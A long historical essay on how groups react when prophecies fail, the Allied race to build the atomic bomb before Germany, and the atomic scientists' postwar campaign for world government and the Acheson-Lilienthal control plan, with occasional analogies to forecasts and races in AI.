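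The most damaging part of Kelly's article is about the researchers' own conduct. Martin's followers believed that one researcher, Henry Riecken, had a special spiritual rank, and Martin told him that he was God's favourite son. He encouraged this, and wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement. On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a long speech about having given up nearly everything, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened at once and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's speech and Martin's message were the two events that best supported the theory, and both followed directly from something Riecken had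 done.

The paid observers interfered too. One of them, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also looked after the Laugheads' children. When a psychologist came to check on the children's welfare, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating. University officials then had the inquiry dropped.

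Kelly concludes that Festinger and his two colleagues knew their main claims were false. They certainly left out facts they had written down, and one scene looks invented. In the book, a believer is unwilling to open a box of documents for fear of breaking its sacred seal. According to the notes, Riecken had sealed the box himself and given it to a paid observer. Festinger also contradicted the book, in which he and his colleagues had counted only eight of the thirty-three people who attended meetings in East Lansing as heavily committed. In 1957, a year after it came out, he wrote that the group's twenty-five to thirty members had "believed completely" in the messages. This is serious misreporting, but it is harder to show that the three men disbelieved their own conclusion, since people who leave out awkward facts have often persuaded themselves that the facts don't matter.

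Not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the study. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls the focus on recruiting narrow and says Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to saucers deepened after the prediction failed. He also doubts that flaws in this one study seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. In *Prophecy and Dissonance*, Stone (2009) had already complained that scholars judged Festinger's work solely by whether believers recruited after a failure.

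Gulyas is right about the wider theory, which psychologists have tested in many laboratory experiments that don't depend on Martin's case, but he is less convincing about her group. Festinger and his colleagues counted the Millerites' failure against Miller's prophecy, not against Christianity. By the same standard, Martin's continuing belief in aliens doesn't show that she still believed in the flood prophecy.

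### Other groups that waited

In a study published in 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for the same reaction in a Pentecostal church whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. On 4 July about 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed there for 42 days. They came out declaring victory. After reviewing the recorded prophecies, they decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. They did not try to recruit converts, although reporters gave them plenty of opportunity.

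Kelly cites this study as showing that members neither kept their conviction nor recruited after the prediction failed. He is right about the recruiting, but two earlier accounts of the study, by the sociologist Robert Balch and the religious historian J. Gordon Melton, report that the members' faith remained firm.

Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter, and some ran up large debts building their refuges. Balch had a rare chance to watch this prophecy fail in person. He, Farnsworth and Wilkins judged in *When The Bombs Drop* (1983) that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

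The researchers spent the evening in the shelters with the believers. In the main one, 5:55 passed and nobody mentioned it. A few hours later a large group went to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen set a new date of 7 May, then suggested 22 or 23 May, and fewer people prepared each time. At a meeting on 16 May he told his followers to "Teach as you never have before!" and offered them a box of his books to hand out, but no one took any. Attendance at the group's feasts fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 11 in late September. Even so, after six months the researchers found only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen, though nearly all his followers in the other three states had left.

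Balch and colleagues thought the difference between the groups came from what happened in the first few hours. Martin's followers were together in one house when their prophecy failed, and Mrs. Shepard's shelters had an intercom, so both leaders could quickly give everyone the same explanation. Jensen's people were scattered and heard his excuses by word of mouth, days apart. The idea is plausible, but Kelly's findings weaken it a good deal, because Martin's group had its explanation within hours, with Riecken's help, and still fell apart.

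The Missoula sect lasted much longer than its first summer suggested. By 1995 Jensen and his deputy Neal Chase had named twenty dates for Armageddon or smaller disasters leading up to it. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) found that the two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. They issued press releases after every failure, urged members to recruit, and at one point claimed "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members instead began making excuses before each date as well as after it, saying that Jensen was only human or that God might be testing them. One former officer said that most people would be shocked if a prediction came true. By 1986 the members had dismantled their shelters.

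The Jehovah's Witnesses, a far larger group, have expected the end on several dates. Failed predictions hurt their recruiting, according to Kelly's summary of Joseph Zygmunt's *Prophetic Failure and Chiliastic Identity* (1970) and Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of how Dutch Witnesses reacted when nothing happened in 1975. But the damage was not permanent. Abrahams's *The Pain of the Millennium* puts the movement's membership at more than two million by 1974, after several of those dates had passed.

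### Do most groups survive?

Scholars of new religions had mostly given up Festinger's claim about recruiting well before Kelly opened the archive, but many kept the idea that groups usually survive. Melton (1985) put this most forcefully in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, writing that tests of this kind "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He argued that a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships, and that outsiders are wrong to think it holds the group together. After a failure, members meet, pray and encourage one another. They then often decide that the prophecy came true in an invisible, spiritual form.

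Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814, at the age of 64, that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came and she soon died. A follower named George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and when he didn't, Turner lost his authority to a rival who named no date.

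Lorne Dawson reviewed the research in 1999 and was more cautious. He warned against relying on Martin's group, since so many of its members were researchers, but still concluded that many groups survive a failed prediction.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this conclusion rests on survivorship bias. If a hundred groups set a date and eighty dissolved within a year, a scholar looking back decades later might find all twenty survivors, which would still have members and archives, but only five of the groups that dissolved. The survival rate would then appear to be 80% (twenty of twenty-five) when it was actually 20%.

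Kelly also thinks the reviewers misjudged the cases they did have. Of five groups Melton counted as survivors, Kelly says two broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and no one can establish what became of another. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it no longer existed. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group ends.

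Kelly's criticism of the reviews is strong, but his own conclusion calls for caution. Survivorship bias is a good reason to think the old estimates were too high, but it doesn't show how high the true rate is. The published cases are also a poor sample, since researchers mostly hear about groups that attract reporters. The groups around Martin, Mrs. Shepard and Jensen are useful because researchers chose them for their predictions, not because they had lasted. The first dissolved, the second held together at least in the short run, and the third shrank but carried on. Three cases are far too few for a base rate, but they fit neither Melton's confidence nor the title of Kelly's article very well.

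Kelly and Melton agree more than their titles suggest about which groups last. Kelly finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's private revelations. Someone who loses faith in a date can still believe in the Bible, which is close to Melton's point about the larger set of beliefs. Jensen's followers in Missoula similarly turned back to Baha'i teachings more than a century old.

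### The Millerites after October 1844

Miller's movement broke into groups that had very different histories. It is therefore misleading to say, as Festinger and his colleagues did, that the movement had almost disappeared by the spring of 1845, or to say, as Melton did, that it had several million living descendants.

Miller publicly confessed his error about the date, although he still expected Christ to return soon. Some of his followers gave up. Others worked out new dates, including one in 1854 that led to the Advent Christian Church, but each attracted fewer people than the last. A larger group decided that the calculation had been slightly wrong and that Christ would come soon, at a time nobody could know.

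The most successful explanation came from Hiram Edson, a believer in Port Gibson, New York. On 22 October he and his neighbours waited in his barn until midnight. At dawn some went home and the rest prayed with Edson, who then set out to comfort other disappointed Adventists. On the way he decided that they had the right day but had expected the wrong event. He now believed that the sanctuary in Miller's calculation was a temple in heaven, not the earth, and that on 22 October Christ had entered its inner room to begin a new stage of his work. This explanation kept all of Miller's arithmetic but, unlike his prediction, could not be checked.

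Edson's idea became a central teaching of the Seventh-day Adventists. Melton says that most Millerites gradually accepted it, but this is hard to believe, because the Seventh-day Adventists had only about 3,500 members when they organised as a church in 1863, while Miller had estimated his own followers at 50,000. Nearly all of the church's later growth came from people who had never waited for Christ in 1844. Anyone who judged the Great Disappointment by the size of the modern church would make the mistake that Kelly describes.

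### How much the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that a failed date does not usually make a group recruit harder. Hardyck and Braden, Balch, Zygmunt and Singelenberg did not find this effect among ordinary believers, and the one study that did is unreliable. Leaders may be an exception, but the best evidence for that covers only two men in Montana.

There is also fairly good evidence that people give up a date more readily than the beliefs around it. Groups that set another date tend to lose followers, as Turner, Jensen and the later Millerites did, while an explanation that nobody can check is much safer for the group. The existing studies aren't enough to determine what share of groups survive.

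None of the modern groups sacrificed as much as the Xhosa, who destroyed their food. Jensen's followers were in debt and embarrassed that summer, but they could go back to work. The Xhosa are a better example of what Festinger meant, because many believers became more determined after the early failures and had far less to return to. People may persist most stubbornly when giving up would mean admitting that they have ruined themselves. This is only a guess, because psychologists have never been able to observe such a case from the inside.

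Changing a forecast is not in itself a sign of bad faith, whether it concerns Armageddon or the arrival of powerful AI. Edson's change protected the belief from any future test, whereas someone who moves a date and says what would disprove the new one can still be proved wrong. How much people will risk on the next date is often a better sign of what they have learned than what they say about the last one. By that measure, most of Jensen's followers had learned a good deal from 1980, though hardly any of those who stayed would have said he was wrong.

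## The race to build the atomic bomb before Germany, 1933 to 1945

The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb believed that uranium could power a bomb vastly stronger than any before it, and that Germany was racing to build one. The first belief was correct, and they could test it in a laboratory, whereas William Miller's followers could only wait to find out whether he was right. But in June 1942 Germany decided not to try to build a bomb. By then the United States had spent less than 1% of what its own bomb would eventually cost.

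### Szilard's head start

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, fled Germany for London in 1933 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September. If a neutron hitting an atomic nucleus released two more neutrons, those two could release four, then eight, until a lump of the material gave off an enormous amount of energy. He did not know which element, if any, would behave this way.

Katja Grace examined whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the danger. She did the research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. She rates his predictions highly because he foresaw that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that they could matter in a war with Germany. His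 attempts to act on these predictions had mixed results.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. Grace could not tell whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it, and concluded that the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), thinks Szilard wanted attention, since officials would have to read a secret military patent closely. They had little reason to be impressed, because no experiment supported him and he planned to start his search for a suitable element with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". The patent was useful mainly because it kept Szilard thinking about the problem. When he heard in January 1939 that German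 chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, he knew at once that he needed to find out how many neutrons each split released.

### A secret that nearly held

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. In March Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the main American physics journal to delay printing their results.

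Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would hold the papers back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Leading British physicists promised to help, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

That left Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his two colleagues also had practical reasons to refuse. They thought a bomb was many years away. They needed money for research on nuclear power, and might not get it if somebody else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy,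 and Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr supporting the plan might have made it more believable. A mistaken American news report then led the French to think the key result had already been published. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish.

His group's paper appeared on 22 April 1939. It estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was realistic. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists sent separate letters to two ministries in Berlin. Grace blames the paper for starting several countries' weapons programmes. But withholding the paper would probably have delayed those programmes by months rather than years. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer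 all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of the news of fission.

Szilard kept urging physicists to keep their fission research secret, with more success. In 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper containing the idea behind the plutonium bomb. By that summer American physicists were censoring one another's work on fission without government help.

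Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed. German physicists also worked out the plutonium idea independently by July 1940. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

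### Einstein's letter

In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the letter alerted Roosevelt and that he responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but she doubts that the committee caused the work to speed up later.

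The American committee was slow and short of money. The government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three. Pressure to move faster came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in early 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate was far too low, but it made the weapon look practical. A British committee took up their work and sent the Americans an encouraging report in 1941, but the American committee's chairman filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He won over several influential Americans, and Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the government's wartime research, then took control of the work and expanded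 it enormously.

Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter, because another part of the government would have set up a similar committee. After the war Einstein said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing." He may have blamed himself for more than he caused. Scientists who feared Hitler did start the American bomb project, but Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant played a larger part than Einstein.

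### What Germany was doing

The scientists intended the bomb as a deterrent. Joseph Rotblat explains in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that they thought only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. Frisch later said he had continued the work because the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists were very probably pursuing it too.

German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, and the war office began a project straight afterwards. By April 1942, German physicists had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months ahead of the Americans.

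That June, Germany decided against an industrial programme to build a bomb. Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. In September, by contrast, the United States gave its own project top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

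The Allies made surprisingly little effort to find out what Germany had decided. They attacked the heavy-water plant, but Ord found that they did very little spying on the German programme until their armies were back in Europe. Groves became sure only in late November or early December 1944 that there was no German bomb, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). By then, the Allies had gone on believing in a race for almost two and a half years after Germany's decision.

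### Why the work continued

The first test of a bomb was then about seven months away, and almost nobody left. *Rotblat Account* (1985) lists the reasons for staying that Rotblat heard from colleagues at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico where he had worked. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These colleagues thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. The physicist Richard Feynman admitted late in life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

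Many of the scientists had joined the project to deter Hitler, but the people in charge had reasons to build the bomb that did not depend on Germany, and they had no plan to stop if Germany had no bomb. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a meeting in May 1943 at which the committee overseeing the project already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. He had also warned that backing out would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two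 billion dollars. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

### The scientists who objected

Rotblat, a Polish member of the British team, began to have doubts when he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. He saw how much effort the bomb took, even for the Americans, and thought Germany could hardly manage it. He stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave within days. Security officers produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved this, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not influence his colleagues. He sailed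 for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was worried about French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Chadwick could reassure Groves by removing everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Wellerstein, who reports Brown's argument, does not think it casts doubt on Rotblat's convictions.

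The project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work earlier, so people there had more time to think. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck, which included Szilard, sent the secretary of war the Franck Report. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, set off an arms race, and spoil the chance of an agreement to place atomic weapons under an international authority. It proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited area. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report with a note suggesting that it needed little attention, because a panel of senior scientists would consider the matter. Four days later the panel, whose members were Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

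In the spring of 1945 Einstein again wrote to Roosevelt on Szilard's behalf, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard had originally wanted to oppose any use of the bomb. The petition went through Byrnes, who disagreed with it, and never reached Truman. Groves responded by firing many of the signers.

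None of these objections changed what happened. The scientists had the most influence in 1940 and 1941, when governments needed them to explain that a bomb was possible, and they used it to get the project started. By the summer of 1945, the army had the designs and the factories and could manage without any one scientist. Roosevelt had also chosen in 1941 to leave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a large mistake, since much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from the scientists.

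### Belfield's warning and the missile gap

Belfield compares the race against Hitler with the missile race against the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The next month a secret American study, the Gaither Report, warned that the country was falling behind. The air force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem in his first summer there, and did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted that he would live to collect.

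In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had passed up the only years in which a crash programme might have let him disarm the United States. Ellsberg thought this undermined the assumption that the Soviets, like Hitler, were bent on conquest, but the American build-up continued.

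Belfield thinks both mistakes mainly sped up the development of dangerous weapons, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the missiles by about five years. He wants people who might call for a crash programme in AI to be highly confident first that a rival is running one. He also warns them to be wary if they are asked to take part for secret reasons, and reminds them that governments can't run such programmes without experts, who are free to refuse.

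Belfield's two cases can't show how often people imagine races that aren't happening. He also mentions another overestimate, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the Soviets had about thirty of the type that caused the alarm. But the Americans also underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to take ten years to build an atomic bomb when they took four. When a reader complained about the choice of cases, Belfield agreed that he had not tried to establish which error was more common and had meant only to give people a memorable warning.

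His estimate of a decade is also a guess. He imagines the bomb arriving after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it might have been easier. This is possible, because the Soviet programme relied heavily on stolen American secrets and expanded right after Hiroshima. But nobody can say which country would have built the first bomb in that case.

### Was racing a reasonable hedge?

Belfield concedes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on the evidence they had. Ord also thinks racing was a reasonable way to ensure that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. The facts known in 1941 support this view. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had set up its project months before Roosevelt received Einstein's letter. Later evidence supports it too. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the atomic bomb, so it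 had the industry to build one. About half of its published nuclear physicists had emigrated, leaving it short of scientists, but those who remained had a promising reactor experiment in April 1942. Heisenberg realised after the war that this had been the time to ask for a far larger programme, and they had not asked. Roosevelt approved the American effort in October 1941, eight months before Germany made its decision, so the scientists had not yet made the mistake that Belfield describes.

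Racing had harmful effects that the Americans could have foreseen. Signs of their work slightly sped up the German programme, which probably made the German bomb they were guarding against a little more likely. The Americans also did much of the research that the Soviets needed. Soviet spies collected roughly 10,000 pages on the bomb, which by common estimates saved their programme a year or two.

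The scientists thought some risks were too great to take, even to win. In the summer of 1942 Teller raised the same worry as Heisenberg, that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take a chance on ending human life. New calculations soon satisfied Teller and the others that such a fire couldn't happen. Ord is glad they checked, but points out that a handful of people did so in secret, without outside review, while hoping for a particular answer.

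The scientists gave much less thought to stopping if Germany dropped out of the race. The early research was a good hedge because it was cheap and the government could have ended it at any time. The factories cost over a hundred times as much, and the United States committed itself to them three months after Germany had given up. A well-placed spy in Berlin that summer would have been very valuable. News that Germany had given up might not have ended the project, since Groves and others came to see other uses for the bomb, but the scientists would then have had to decide whether they wanted to build it for those uses.

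## The atomic scientists' campaign for world government, and what replaced it

After the destruction of Hiroshima made the bomb public, the scientists who had built it could argue about it outside their laboratories. Many warned that it would end civilisation unless nations gave up some of their independence. The more cautious wanted an international authority to run atomic energy, while others wanted a world government that could make and enforce laws on war and weapons, binding on states. Most of their technical forecasts proved right. Their main political forecast was that the world had to unite or be destroyed, and neither has happened in eighty years.

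### The case for world government

In September 1945 Einstein told an interviewer that the only salvation for the human race "lies in the creation of a world government", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. The reasoning behind this view had five steps:

1. The United States cannot keep the bomb to itself, because physicists everywhere know the science behind it.
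2. No defence can stop enough of the bombs from reaching their targets.
3. Countries that fear one another will therefore race to build more and better bombs.
4. The race will end in a war that destroys civilisation.
5. Treaties between independent states cannot prevent that war, so only a world government can.

In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of groups at the wartime laboratories, put the case to the public in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that sold 100,000 copies. Time's review, *World War III Preview*, recommended it to "Americans who would like to die a natural death". Readers learned that one bomb above Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. The radar expert Louis Ridenour explained why even elaborate defences would let many bombs through. The physicist Edward Condon warned that saboteurs could keep a bomb under the counter of a candy store,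 and that only a police state could guard against this. The chemist Harold Urey expected Americans to lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

Here is how the five claims have fared:

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| No lasting secret | Held. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. |
| No defence | Held so far. No country can stop a large missile attack. |
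| An arms race | Held. |
| A war that destroys civilisation | Has not happened. |
| Only world government can prevent it | Has not held so far. There is no world government, and there has been no nuclear war. |

The arms race was as bad as people had feared. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

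The scientists were experts on secrecy and defence, which were questions of physics and engineering, but they had no special knowledge of how governments behave, and their argument went wrong where it depended on that. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), Ivan Oelrich credited Ridenour with foreseeing cruise missiles and Urey with foreseeing the fear and secrecy the bomb would bring. But none of the contributors foresaw a long standoff between two superpowers. They imagined several wary powers in shifting alliances, as in Europe before 1914, and thought the threat of retaliation would restrain leaders much less than it seems to have done.

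The atomic scientists could have found some evidence at the time against their pessimism about an arms race. The European armies of the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas and hardly used it against one another, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. This one example could not show that atomic bombs would also go unused, but it was a reason to doubt that an arms race had to end in their use.

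### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The claim that the secret would not last proved correct on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. Several well-placed people had guessed the date in advance.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | 1948 |
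| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | September 1945 | Ten years | 1955 |
| Groves, to a Senate committee | By early 1946 | 20 to 60 years | 1965 at the earliest |
| Irving Langmuir, a chemist who had visited the Soviet Union | 1946 | Perhaps three years | 1949 |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 1946 | About five years, for almost any industrial nation | 1951 |
| The CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 possible | 1953 |

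Groves knew more about the American project than anyone else, but he made the worst predictions of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. He gave three different ranges in the space of three months in 1945, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. He had asked American industrialists how long the Soviets would need to copy their factories, and their answers made him more confident. In June 1948, as War on the Rocks recounts, he wrote that the Soviets would have needed at least ten years even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints in August 1945. He also believed they lacked good uranium.

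The CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested one. Its drafters had called such estimates educated guesswork. Soviet security was exceptionally tight, and according to the National Security Archive, the analysts were so occupied with Soviet intentions in general that they neglected the nuclear question.

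The scientists' estimates were much closer than Groves's. Time reported that Langmuir scoffed at Groves's figures because he had met Soviet scientists and thought they were excellent. Seitz and Bethe's estimate was two years too late, but they were estimating how long a country would need without stolen secrets. Spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Without them, it would have produced a bomb in 1950 or 1951, about when Seitz and Bethe expected it. Groves also helped the Soviets by supporting publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had made the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

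### Letters, lobbying and an early victory

In late 1945 four scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had separated uranium, began a survey of opinion called "Letters on World Government". They wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, and more than 100 replied, according to the foreign-policy magazine Inkstick. The scientists were sensible to seek advice so far outside their own field, but they already stated in their letter that nations must give up "power to declare war and keep armies". The main question they left open was whether to do this at once or let the new United Nations develop into a world government.

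In May 1946 Einstein and Leo Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which set out to raise a million dollars for public education. It published six statements that it said all scientists accepted, including that a war would surely destroy civilisation and that the only solution was international control and ultimately the elimination of war. Physicists were qualified to predict how cheap bombs would become, but not whether nations could have them and still avoid war.

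The scientists were most effective when they campaigned on something narrower than world government. In October 1945 the War Department's supporters in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have given soldiers a share in running atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence supported it, but many younger scientists thought it would ruin their field. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, the four main laboratories agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and in August 1946 it became the Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

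Civilian control was worth having whether or not the world was about to end, but the act was a mixed success. Congress tightened the act's secrecy rules after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in early 1946, and the act ended most wartime sharing of atomic secrets with Britain, which then built its own bomb. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) counts the campaign as a victory, but says the scientists' influence soon faded as public interest fell and they returned to research and teaching.

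The campaign for civilian control also took up much of the scientists' time. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists put far more thought into civilian control than into their government's plans for international control. The fight over the civilian control bill also divided Congress along party lines, which carried over into the debate about an agreement with the Soviet Union.

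### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

The idea of international control predated the movement. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished and to begin talks on controlling it. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill rejected the idea and wanted Bohr locked up or at least warned.

By January 1946 the American government was committed to seeking some agreement. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that asked five consultants to design one. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. In about seven weeks the group produced the most detailed plan of the period, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

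They first tried to design a system in which countries promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked compliance, but they unanimously gave it up. A country making fuel for power stations takes most of the same steps as a country making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its government intended. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, and few talented people would want such dreary work. Inspectors could also miss a factory using a method unknown to them. Every country would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

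Their solution was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations:

- The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium was the essential material, because nothing else in nature could sustain a chain reaction.
- It alone could refine these metals, run the reactors that made bomb material and do research on atomic explosives.
- Countries and companies could run safer activities under licence, such as research reactors and some power stations. These would use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be very hard to turn into bombs.
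- The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations.

This would have made violations much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully refine uranium, anyone else refining it was breaking the agreement, whatever the motive. A country could still have seized the plants on its own soil, since the Authority's guards could not have stopped an army. But according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the plan became known, a seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other countries would have plants of their own and could use that time to arm. The plan would therefore have left every major power able to build bombs, but not suddenly or in secret.

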